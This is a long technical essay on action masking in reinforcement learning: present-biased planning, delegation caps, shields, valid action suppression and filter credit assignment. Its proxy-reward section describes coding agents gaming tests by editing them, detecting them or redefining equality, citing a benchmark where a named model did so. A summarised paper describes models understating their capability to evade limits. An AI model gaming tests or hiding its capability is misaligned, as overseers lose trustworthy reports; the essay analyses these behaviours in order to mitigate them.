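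Procrastination does much more harm when the cost of finishing grows. Suppose an agent must finish a task and can do so now at a cost of 1, but each postponement multiplies the cost by 1.9. With β = ½, finishing on the next step seems to cost 0.95, so the agent waits, then makes the same calculation again. After ten postponements the cost is 613. Masking "wait" on the first step would have kept it at 1. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) proves that this structure, a chain of nodes that each have their own exit to the goal, is the worst possible. If a graph contains no such pattern with k exits, even in disguised form, the agent's cost is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the lowest possible cost.

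### Options that have to stay

The deadline worked by removing a plan that the student would have followed with bad results. Kleinberg and Oren were surprised to find that a planner who goes further and removes every route except one good one can still fail.

In one graph of the same shape as theirs, the first action costs 4 and leads to a fork. The upper route costs 10 and then 1, and the lower costs 5 and then 9. The reward is 20 and β is ½, so the agent quits if the remaining cost seems to be more than 10.

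| Routes on the list | Seems to cost at the start | Seems to cost at the fork | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper only | 9.5 | 10.5 | Quits at the fork | −4 |
| Lower only | 11 | – | Never starts | 0 |
| Both | 9.5, by the upper route | 9.5, by the lower route | Reaches the goal | 2 |

The agent sets out because it expects to take the upper route. At the fork, the upper route's first action seems to take too much effort, so the agent takes the lower route, which alone would never have persuaded it to set out. The upper route has to stay on the list even though the agent never takes it, and it helps only because the agent mispredicts its own behaviour. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist and ends up a contented amateur.

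The pruning formula gave a change of zero for masking an action the policy never picks, but it assumes the policy's other choices stay the same. This holds for a reactive policy with frozen values. An agent that plans ahead, or keeps learning after the mask is added, may act differently in earlier states because an action is no longer available in a later one.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Fomin and Strømme, 2019) gives a larger example, in which a student called Bob takes a five-day course worth 59 units of effort to him. His bias makes the current day's work feel three times as large as it is. He first plans to work evenly, which would take 46 units in all, but after the first day he switches to a plan with less work now and more later. A day later he switches again, and on the last day he faces 21 units of work that feel like 63, so he gives up. The only mask that helps removes the third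 plan and keeps the other two, because Bob wouldn't start without the first and would quit on the second day without the second. With this mask, he follows the second plan and finishes with a total effort of 48 units.

Such restrictions are hard to find in general. Tang and colleagues proved that finding any set of deletions that brings the agent to the goal is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every graph would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known efficient solution. Fomin and Strømme asked whether simple solutions are easier to find. If the planner leaves a single route with no choices, an algorithm can find the best one in time proportional to the size of the graph, but the problem becomes NP-complete if even one node may keep a choice.

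The hardness proof for a single choice uses costs that grow exponentially with the size of the graph, which few real tasks would have. If the costs are whole numbers with a modest total, and the number of nodes with a choice is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Kleinberg and Oren also show that the smallest sufficient graph is sparse, with only the path the agent follows and at most one other arrow out of each node. A planner therefore never needs to leave more than two actions in any state on the path: the one the agent takes and another that it only expects to take.

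### Agents that foresee their bias

Economists call an agent "naive" if it believes it will choose without bias from the next step on, and "sophisticated" if it correctly predicts its own biased choices. Learned policies could be either. An agent is naive if it adds the cost of its next action to β times a value from Q-learning, which assumes that the best moves will follow. It would be sophisticated if it used values from Sarsa, which reflect what it actually does next.

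Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, show that foresight makes the planner's problem much simpler. A sophisticated agent that has to reach the goal incurs at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost, regardless of the graph's size, whereas a naive agent's cost can be exponentially higher. The smallest set of options that brings a sophisticated agent to the goal is always a single path. An agent willing to follow a path when other routes are open will also follow it when they are removed, because it predicted its own behavior correctly and the prediction didn't depend on those routes. A polynomial-time algorithm can find the path that needs the smallest reward.

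The trick with the fork also fails on a sophisticated agent. The agent would know at the start that it was going to take the lower route, so the task would seem to cost 11 and it would refuse to begin. No set of deletions changes this, so the sophisticated agent cannot get the return of 2 that the naive agent gets by mistake.

Larger rewards can backfire too. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' graphs, the first action costs 3. The agent can then finish for 3, or take a free detour to a place where finishing costs 5. The model scales up present costs instead of discounting later ones, so with β = ½ the agent compares twice the current cost plus all later costs with the full reward. With a reward of 9, the agent wouldn't finish after the detour, because finishing there would count as 10. It therefore knows it will take the direct route, and it completes the task. With a reward of 10, it would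 finish after the detour. It foresees that it will take the detour, counts the total cost as 11 and refuses to start. Masking the detour solves the problem without changing the reward, while raising the reward solves it only from 11 upward.

The ranking of the two kinds of agent reverses when actions bring rewards instead of costs. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait while it grows to 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and finally 13.03. With β = ½, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop one step before the end, and therefore one step before that, and so on back to the beginning, so it takes 1 at once. A naive agent keeps expecting to wait until the end but stops at 6.86. If a mask removes the option of stopping at 6.86, the sophisticated agent no longer expects to stop early, and it waits for 13.03. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a graph with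 n nodes, deleting a fraction 2/k of the arrows is enough to guarantee at least n^(−k) of the best possible reward. This guarantee is weak, but without deletions the agent may collect an exponentially small share.

### Learning to precommit

In these graphs, an outside designer deletes the options. A learning agent might also learn to restrict its own options. Kurth-Nelson and Redish studied this in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010) and reviewed the results in *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012). Their agent first picks one of two states. In state C, it can choose between a small reward soon and a large reward later. In state N, only the large, later reward is available, so entering N is a commitment.

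An agent with a single discount factor never has a reason to commit. Suppose that in C the small reward is 10 after one step and the large one is 18 after three. The agent prefers the small reward if γ is below about 0.75, and it has the same preference however far in advance it decides.

The agent in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009) consists of many learners that work in parallel. Each learner has its own discount factor and its own table of values, and the agent acts on the average of their values. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward after d steps is worth 1/(1 + d) of its size. In state C, the small reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the large one 18/4 = 4.5, so the agent would take the small one. Three steps earlier, the values are 10/5 = 2 and 18/7 = 2.57, so the agent enters N.

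They tested four reinforcement-learning models with hyperbolic discounting, and only this one precommitted. The other three discounted hyperbolically only across a single transition or where there was no choice, so their preferences didn't reverse with distance. The failure may be easy to fix, since *Discounting of reward sequences* reports unpublished simulations in which one of the three precommitted after a minor change to how it counted the remaining reward.

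The model predicts that the most impulsive agents prefer commitment most strongly, if enough time passes between the commitment and the choice. Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, found something similar in people. Precommitment was more effective than willpower at helping participants, especially the more impulsive ones, choose large delayed rewards. The model also predicts that small differences in how people value distant rewards can determine whether they commit at all. For two people whose choices fit nearly the same hyperbolic curve, it predicted that one would want to commit and the other would avoid committing.

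Whether a policy would choose to restrict itself is therefore a poor guide for a planner deciding how much to restrict it. Most reinforcement-learning agents have a single discount factor. The robot with γ = 0.7 would never enter N to avoid the small job, but masking that job more than doubles the planner's return.

### When the policy sees something the planner doesn't

So far the planner has known the cost and reward of every action, and could in principle have scripted the best route. But a short-sighted policy may still have information worth using. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) work out which options to leave such a decision-maker. They combine uncertainty about later tastes, as in Kreps's model, with a temptation to spend too early.

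A person divides wealth y between consumption now, c, and savings for later, k. A shock θ determines how useful present consumption is, and only the later self, who makes the choice, observes it. The two selves maximise

planner: E[θU(c) + W(k)]

chooser: θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W are increasing, concave utility functions. Both care about θ in the same way, and they disagree only about how much the future matters. The planner picks a set of allowed combinations with c + k ≤ y. Since it can't observe θ, it can't assign a combination to each shock by order, and has to rely on the chooser to pick the intended one. If (c, k) is the combination meant for shock θ, and (c′, k′) is the one meant for any other shock, the incentive constraint is

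θ · [U(c) − U(c′)] ≥ β · [W(k′) − W(k)]

In words, the chooser must never prefer the combination meant for a different shock.

The same problem arises when a robot has to divide one battery charge between a morning and an afternoon. The robot can see how busy the morning is, but it undervalues the afternoon, weighting that utility by β < 1. Both utilities are logarithmic, and the morning's has weight θ, which is 0.8 on a quiet morning and 1.2 on a busy one, with equal probability. The planner would like the robot to use a share θ/(1 + θ) of its charge in the morning, which is 44.4% on quiet mornings and 54.5% on busy ones. If the robot is free to use any amount, it uses θ/(θ + β), which is always more.

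The planner's first idea might be to allow exactly the two ideal shares. On a quiet morning the robot is tempted to take the larger one. It resists if

β · log(0.556/0.455) ≥ 0.8 · log(0.545/0.444)

which holds for β above about 0.82. In that range the mask achieves everything the planner wants, even though the robot is biased, because the gap between the two shares is too wide for a small bias to bridge.

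For β between 0.67 and 0.82, the planner has to distort both options. With β = 0.75, the best pair is 46.8% and 56.4%. Raising the lower share makes it more attractive on a quiet morning, and raising the higher share makes it too large for one. Both changes make the outcome somewhat worse for the planner, but they let the robot keep using its observations.

Below β = 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, the planner should give the robot no choice and fix the share at 50%. At that value, the robot on a quiet morning weighs present against future in the same proportion as the planner does on a busy one, since 0.8/0.67 = 1.2/1. Any larger share that the robot would decline on a quiet morning is therefore no better for the planner on a busy morning than the smaller share, so offering it gains nothing, and at a lower β it would do harm.

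This table gives the planner's average loss compared with the ideal shares, in thousandths of a unit of utility.

| β | Any share allowed | Best list of shares | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 0 (44.4% and 54.5%) | 10.1 |
| 0.75 | 20.4 | 1.8 (46.8% and 56.4%) | 10.1 |
| 0.60 | 63.9 | 10.1 (50% only) | 10.1 |

Giving the policy full freedom is better than giving it no choice when its bias is mild, but worse when its bias is stronger. The best list of allowed actions is at least as good as either option at any level of bias.

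Amador and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives these three ranges for any two shocks and adds that the planner never has to "burn money", which means allowing a combination that wastes some of the budget to make that combination less tempting. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected this in a 2013 comment, showing that burning money can be part of the best arrangement even with two shocks. The correction doesn't affect the battery example. With two shocks, waste can help only if the combination for the high shock leaves nothing for later. Logarithmic utility makes an empty battery in the afternoon infinitely bad, so the planner can always deter the robot with less loss by shifting charge from afternoon to morning. With three shocks, Amador and colleagues found that wasting some of the budget may be optimal when the middle shock is rare. An ordinary mask can't implement this because it can only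 delete options, and burning money requires making an option worse.

### Why a cap is often enough

The list has two shares because there are only two kinds of morning. When θ can take any value in a range, the best restriction is often simpler. The planner caps present consumption, which is equivalent to setting a minimum level of savings, and allows any amount up to the cap.

For the highest shocks, the robot's private information has no value to the planner. A biased robot with shock θ chooses as the planner would with the higher shock θ/β. If the highest possible shock is 1.2 and β is 0.9, a robot that sees θ = 1 behaves as though θ were 1.11, which is possible, but one that sees θ = 1.15 behaves as though θ were 1.28, which exceeds the maximum. The planner would therefore like all robots with shocks above 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 to use less, and has no reason to let them use different amounts.

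The best cap is somewhat tighter than this argument alone implies. If θp is the lowest shock at which the cap binds, then

θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp]

The cap is then the amount the planner would choose for the average of all the shocks at which it binds, and the robot just reaches it when the shock is θp. If θ is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 and β is 0.9, θp is about 0.98 and the cap is 52% of the battery. The cap binds on just over half of all mornings. On the others, the robot chooses to use between 47% and 52%. If β is 0.8 or less, the cap binds every morning and the robot always uses 50%.

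A planner could also remove a range of shares below the cap, which would push some robots down to the lower end of the gap and others up to the higher end. The planner gains from those that move down and loses from those that move up. Cutting a gap therefore pays only if many more shocks lie near its lower end, which requires the density f of the shocks to fall steeply. Amador and colleagues show that a simple cap is the best restriction exactly when, roughly speaking, θf′(θ)/f(θ) is at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β) for all shocks up to θp. With β = 0.9 the limit is −11, which most ordinary distributions satisfy. (The Ambrus and Egorov comment also affects the continuous case, where waste can again arise for the highest shocks.)

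Amador and colleagues relate their problem to one that Bengt Holmström posed in the 1970s, in which a manager delegates a decision to an informed but biased subordinate and chooses which decisions to permit. In the standard example, θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the manager wants the action to equal θ, and the subordinate wants it to equal θ + b. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the action and the one they wanted. If b is below one half, the manager does best by permitting all actions up to 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the manager's average loss is 0.040 under full discretion, 0.029 with a cap at 0.8, and 0.083 with the action fixed at 0.5. In this example too, the cap restricts the subordinate only when θ is high, where the subordinate would otherwise always choose too high an action.

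*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same quadratic model to AI agents whose bias and capability are both unknown. The designer tests each model and then decides which actions to permit. A model can understate its capability on the tests but can't overstate it. If more capable models are less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew each model's bias and capability, because the models that should get more freedom can prove how capable they are. If more capable models are more biased, they would hide their capability to avoid tighter limits. The tests then don't help her set limits, and her best option is to permit the same set of actions for every model.

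The designer can also limit what an AI knows. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to structure both the information and the discretion of an AI whose alignment is unknown, to bound the damage it could do. The human and the machine can also swap roles. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI narrows the list of actions and a person chooses from it. The best list still depends only on who knows what and how far their goals differ, though the paper calls its action sets fundamentally different from action masks because masks aim to raise an algorithm's reward.

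### Proxy rewards

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they train a policy on a proxy that is easier to score. For example, a coding agent might earn reward for passing tests when the goal is working software. A policy is usually said to be "reward hacking" when it raises its proxy score while failing at the real goal.

Here are some possible values for a coding agent with a bug to repair.

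| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests so that they pass | 10 | −5 |
| Write code that recognises the tests | 9 | −5 |
| Repair the bug | 8 | 10 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

A policy that maximises the proxy edits the tests. If the planner masks that action, the policy writes code that recognises the tests, and the true return is still −5. Masking both exploits raises the true return to 10. Masking therefore helps if the remaining action with the highest proxy score has a higher true return than the top-scoring action on the full list. For a strong optimiser, this usually means masking every exploit that scores higher on the proxy than honest work, and missing one can cancel the entire benefit. A weaker policy that spreads its choices would gain something from each exploit removed.

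*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) repeats a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A mask can make a hackable proxy unhackable. If the mask allows only "repair" and "give up", any change that raises the proxy return makes repair more likely, which also raises the true return.

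The cap from the savings problem works less well for many proxy rewards. Amador and colleagues' chooser gives too much weight to the present, but it responds to the shock in the way the planner wants. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, while the planner also cares about breakages. The robot will always drive at the speed limit, even when its camera shows that a parcel is fragile, so letting it choose from a range of speeds has no option value. The planner might as well set the speed directly, and should set separate speeds for fragile and sturdy parcels if it can tell them apart.

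Restricting actions isn't one of the usual remedies for reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sorts existing remedies into those that correct the reward, those that regularise the policy and those that involve people. A direct test of masking as a remedy would be to train a policy on a proxy reward, mask the actions on which the proxy and the true reward disagree, and measure the true return with and without the mask. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

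The closest example is *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents could normally read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access restored their performance on the solvable tasks and stopped them from editing the tests. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that cheated mainly by editing tests. The agents could still write code that recognised specific tests, or redefine operators such as "equals" so that comparisons came out true.

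Editing the tests was of little use for honest work, so barring it did almost no harm. Reading them helped with both cheating and honest work, since agents use tests to find their own mistakes. In the bug example, suppose that hiding the tests reduces the true value of an attempted repair from 10 to 6. If the agent would otherwise cheat with probability q, its return with visible tests is 10 − 15q, so hiding them is better only if q is above 27%. *ImpossibleBench* can't be used to estimate q for ordinary work, because honest work never passes the tests on its modified tasks, which makes cheating unusually attractive.

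## How masking changes what a policy learns

The pruning test works for a frozen policy, but a policy that trains under a mask tries different actions, sees different results and ends up with different parameters than it would without one. It may learn faster because it wastes fewer attempts. It also learns nothing about the actions it can never try, though this may not matter until someone removes the mask.

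### The gradient under a mask

Many policies learn by following a policy gradient. The program samples an action a, observes the return G that follows, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more likely, in proportion to G. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the logit of a and −π(b|s) with respect to the logit of every other action b, so a positive return raises the chosen action's logit and lowers all the others.

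Huang and Ontañón work this out for their example with four actions, each with a logit of 1.0. If the policy picks the first action and the return is 1, the gradient is

no mask: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

third action masked: (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The mask raises the probability of each of the three remaining actions from 1/4 to 1/3, which changes their entries. The entry for the third action is zero because its logit no longer affects the probabilities.

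The policy gradient theorem guarantees that such steps follow the slope of the expected return, provided the policy is differentiable in its parameters. Huang and Ontañón prove that the theorem still applies with a mask. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit as it is or replaces it with the constant M. Both operations are differentiable, so the network and the mask together form a differentiable policy, and the second vector is that policy's true gradient. The program is therefore improving the return of the masked policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what the network would do with the mask off.

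### Learning speed with and without restrictions

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón tested masks on a small real-time strategy game in which the agent earned one point for each resource a worker picked up and another for bringing it back to base. Each command names a unit by its location on the map. Usually only two locations hold a unit that can take orders, so a random choice of location is valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

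They compared masking with the usual alternative of allowing invalid commands and subtracting a penalty for each one, using penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. All agents trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, and the scores are averages over four random seeds. The last column gives the masked agents' scores when they played without the mask.

| Map | Masked | Best penalised agent | Mask removed after training |
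|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. The penalised agents took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps, and on the three larger maps they improved little after that. Most of them learned to stop giving invalid commands but didn't learn to harvest. Even on the smallest map, their score fell from 40 with a penalty of 0.01 to 30 with a penalty of 0.1, and to zero with a penalty of 1.

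The mask was also incomplete, because it covered only the choice of which unit to command and which unit to attack. The agent could still send a worker into a wall, but removing most of the useless commands was enough.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a version that sampled actions from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones, a mismatch that is easy to introduce by accident. In the example with four actions, suppose every action earns a return of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The correct masked gradient then averages zero, but the mismatched one averages about +0.08 for each allowed action and −0.25 for the barred one, so the parameters keep moving. In the game, this version's policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for the correct version. On the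 smallest map, however, it averaged almost 60 because it learned to cross the map for more resources. A score of 40 was therefore not the best possible there, and the correctly masked agents had learned a lower-scoring policy.

Masking strategy-game commands that the rules forbid is a favourable case, since the mask removes nothing of value. In four kinds of experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues measured learning under shields, which remove actions that are possible but dangerous.

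In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them it also had to avoid lingering on a bomb. The shielded robots tended to learn faster, and only the unshielded ones had episodes with negative reward. In a driving task, a car learned to circle a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners all found the optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly. The shield prevented every violation of these rules and did not change the learning curve.

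Some of the speed-up in the grid worlds may come from extra updates. When the shield overrode a move, the program updated the values of both the proposed move and the executed one. A robot that ranked three moves could get four updates from one override, while an unshielded robot got one per step. In the larger grid world, only the robot that ranked three moves and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the optimal path.

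*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield as a mask throughout training on two tasks. On a grid with lava and slippery ground, the unshielded agent eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. On a grid with a pursuing adversary, the unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low. As on the narrow bridge, a restriction helps learning most when an unrestricted agent rarely survives long enough to learn which actions work.

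### Valid action suppression

Besides exploration, unmasked agents learn slowly because training against an action where it is invalid can also make it less likely where it is valid. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor and has to go down a staircase at the other end. "Descend" works only on the staircase, so each time the agent tries it in the corridor, training makes it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, "descend" also becomes less likely on the staircase, where the agent has never been and where it is the only action that leads to the goal. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect.

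They assume that the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, which in a neural network would be the activations of the last hidden layer, and w_a is a list of weights that all states share. On average, an update changes the logit of a in proportion to π(a|s) times its advantage. In the corridor that advantage is negative, so each update shifts the weights for "descend" away from the corridor's features. At the staircase s*, the logit falls by

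κ = η · φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) · |Adv(s,a)| · φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate and the expectation is over the states the agent visits. Let K be the sum of these falls over all the updates before the agent first reaches the staircase. If all n actions started out equally likely, then

π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

The n stays in the bound because the changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero. When the logit for "descend" falls, the other logits rise by the same amount in total, so the softmax denominator can't fall below its starting value.

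With 43 actions, "descend" starts with a probability of 2.3%. By the time K reaches 5.4, that probability is at most about 0.01%. An agent on the staircase would then need about 10,000 action choices, on average, to try it once, up from 43 at the start.

The bound requires that the invalid action be worse than the alternatives in every state the agent visits, and that the features of the staircase overlap with those of the visited states, so that κ is positive. If the network represented the staircase completely separately, nothing that happened in the corridor would affect the policy at the staircase.

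The first condition has to be stronger than Zabounidis and colleagues make it. The invalid action must be worse than the policy's average, which is probably the normal case once a policy is fairly competent. They require only a gap between the invalid action and the best valid one, and deduce that the invalid action has a negative advantage. But an action can be worse than the best and still better than the average, as the detour on the loading dock was when the robot chose at random. If most of the valid moves in a room lead into lava, an action that does nothing has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

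The bound is also exponential in K, but not necessarily in training time. Each update is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes rare.

The measurements match the prediction fairly well. In the survival game Craftax, only five to eight of the 43 actions are typically valid, and "descend" requires a ladder and eight killed monsters. Without a mask, the policy's probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. In a MiniHack task with a row of rooms, the probability of opening an adjacent door also fell, from 9% to less than 0.1%. With masks, both probabilities stayed between roughly 50% and 100%.

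A standard way to keep actions from dying out is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus, weighted by β, for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues show that this keeps the probability above

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest reward. The guarantee is very weak at ordinary settings. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the floor is e^(−10,000). Raising it to one in a thousand would take a β of about 14, and the agent would then care far more about being unpredictable than about its reward.

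In these tasks, suppression mostly delays learning rather than preventing it. In the MiniHack task, one type of network reached a return of 1.0 after 84% of its training without a mask and after 63% with one. After a billion steps of Craftax, the same type of network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of Craftax, it scored slightly higher without a mask. A mask therefore helps most when training is short or when all later progress depends on one rare action.

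Suppression may also have contributed to the failures in the strategy game, though nobody has tested this. A penalty makes the advantage of an invalid command more negative, so the policy should suppress the same command faster in states where it is valid. That would be consistent with the results for the agents with the largest penalty, which learned to avoid invalid commands but scored almost nothing on any map.

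### When the mask comes off

A mask gives the barred action a gradient of zero. This prevents suppression but also gives the policy no information about that action in the states where the mask applies.

Suppose the parcel robot trains at the edge of the dock with "forward" masked, and all three logits start at zero. Training raises the logit of "left" to 1.5 and lowers that of "right" to −1.5, while "forward" stays at zero. With the mask on, the robot goes left 95% of the time and its expected return is 8.92. If someone removes the mask, it drives off the edge 18% of the time and its expected return is −10.2. "Forward" now ranks above "right", even though "right" is a safe detour. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) reports the same effect in factory scheduling, where training under a mask lowers a poor valid action more than an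 invalid one.

Shared parameters can make this worse. "Forward" is the right move on most of the dock, so training raises its weights there, and the increase carries over to the edge. An unmasked robot would correct this by falling a few times, but the mask prevents those falls, so the masked robot never learns the correction.

This helps explain why the performance of Huang and Ontañón's agents dropped more on larger maps when the mask was removed. Suppose training raises the logit of the right unit by 4, lowers that of the other valid unit by 4 and leaves every invalid location at zero. Without the mask, the agent still picks a valid unit 80% of the time on a 4×4 map, which has 14 invalid locations, but only 9% of the time on a 24×24 map, which has 574. The real agents did better than that on the 24×24 map, but they still gave about 150 of their 200 commands to locations with no usable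 unit. An invalid command only wastes a turn in this game, but on the dock it would mean losing the robot.

Huang and Ontañón took some encouragement from these scores because the agents did much better without the mask than penalised agents did, but this holds only on the three larger maps. On the smallest, the agent with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, against 33.5 for the agent whose mask had been removed.

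Zabounidis and colleagues trained three types of network with masks in Craftax, and all three scored −0.9 once the masks were removed. Each point of health an agent loses lowers its score by 0.1, so this is roughly the score for dying without having achieved anything. The result may differ from the strategy game's because Craftax has monsters and hunger, which soon kill an agent that wastes its turns.

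They address this by training the network to predict which actions are valid. They add a small classifier for each action to the network's last shared layer, and train the classifiers on the true masks while the policy trains under those masks. At test time, the classifiers' predictions can replace the true masks. The extra task also changes the features. Under ordinary masking, the network's activations in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't had a correlation of 0.8 or more, since training did not reward telling them apart. With the classifiers, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

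The classifier's training loss had a large effect on the policy's score. The classifier was right 99% of the time, but with 43 actions, a 1% error rate would mean at least one mistake in about a third of all states, if errors were independent. Most of those mistakes are harmless because the policy would never have picked the action. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each error by how much it would change the policy's choices. With this weighting, the largest network scored 43.2 under predicted masks, compared with 21.2 for a standard loss that treats all actions alike.

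Here are the Craftax scores for all three networks.

| Training | Mask at test time | Feedforward | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask | None | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Mask and classifier | Predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The predicted mask recovers almost all of what the masked agents lost. But the hybrid network's score of 43.2 is about the same as the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask, and well below the 48.8 that the same network scores with true masks. An engineer who knows that the mask won't be available after training could get about the same score by training without one, if she can accept slower training and invalid actions along the way. The classifier has the advantage that she can inspect and correct it, and it improved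 the hybrid network even when the true mask was available. However, it needs true masks to learn from, which usually requires a simulator.

### Which action gets the credit

With an override, unlike with a mask, the policy proposes one action and the shield executes another. The program then has to attribute the result to one of the two.

The greedy robot values "forward" at 10 because it remembers the ramp. At the edge it proposes "forward", the shield substitutes "left", and the parcel arrives for a return of 9. The program can then update the value of "left" alone, or it can also update "forward", using either the return that followed or a punishment. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the two options that update "forward". The results below assume a punishment that sets the value of "forward" to −1.

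| After an override, the program | Learned value of "forward" | Return with the shield | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only "left" | 10 | 9 | −100 |
| Also credits "forward" with the result | 9 | 9 | −45.5 |
| Also punishes "forward" | −1 | 9 | 9 |

As long as the shield is on, the choice makes no difference to this robot. With the shield off, the first robot drives over the edge, the second is indifferent between "forward" and "left" and falls half the time, and the third is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even punishment may leave unsafe actions in the final policy, so they keep the shield on after training in both cases. Punishment can also distort learning. In their larger grid world, every punished robot settled on a longer path than necessary.

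More recent work disagrees about whether the critic, which estimates values, should learn from the executed action or the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, since otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions that never happened. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the proposed action. They treat the safety filter as part of the environment, so proposing "forward" is a real choice, and the resulting left turn is its consequence.

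Either convention works if the whole program follows it. Problems arise when the program trains the critic on executed actions but then uses it to rate the policy's unfiltered proposals. The filter blocks every unsafe proposal, so the critic has no data to support its ratings of them. The textbook's convention therefore requires the program to filter each action before the critic evaluates it. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, doing so for every training target slowed training by a factor of about six.

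Which action to record also depends on what the program is learning. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns a policy and a model of its environment at the same time. The agent stores the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train the model. A model trained on proposed actions would predict that driving forward at the edge moves the robot to the left.

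### Many proposals, one executed action

Treating the filter as part of the environment also has a drawback. When the robot chooses its speed near the edge, a projection filter reduces any speed above 0.2 metres per second to 0.2, so proposals of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 have identical results. If the best speed is 0.1 and the policy currently proposes 0.7, a slightly lower proposal earns the same return, so the data contain no evidence that the policy should slow down.

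Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term "action aliasing" for cases where the filter maps different proposals to the same action. They prove that the true value function is flat across those proposals. A policy that learns by following the critic's slope therefore gets no signal for choosing among them. A more accurate critic makes the problem worse, because an inaccurate one still has some slope there.

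They compare two places to put the filter. It can sit in the environment or be the last layer of the policy, in which case the program differentiates through it. In the example, the executed speed is then the smaller of the proposal and 0.2, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is exactly zero when the proposal is above 0.2, however rough the critic is. The second design should therefore do worse. With TD3, an algorithm that follows the critic's slope, it did much worse on three of four tasks, and several runs failed to converge. With A2C, which samples actions and compares their returns with an estimate of the state's value, the two designs are mathematically identical.

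The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w · (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 0.3, a proposal of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.075 and a proposal of 0.3 incurs 0.003, so slowing down reduces the penalty. Once the policy proposes 0.2 or less, the penalty is zero, and the ordinary reward can lead it to 0.1. The penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best for a policy that always proposes the same action in a given state, because such a policy can propose the safe action and avoid the penalty.

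A policy that samples around its intended action will sometimes overshoot the safety boundary, and the penalty then pushes it away from that boundary. This probably explains why, in Markgraf and colleagues' A2C experiments, the penalty greatly improved returns on a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the best actions are well inside the safe set, but slightly reduced them on a navigation task whose best route runs close to the obstacles. Large penalty weights also hurt performance on the pendulum.

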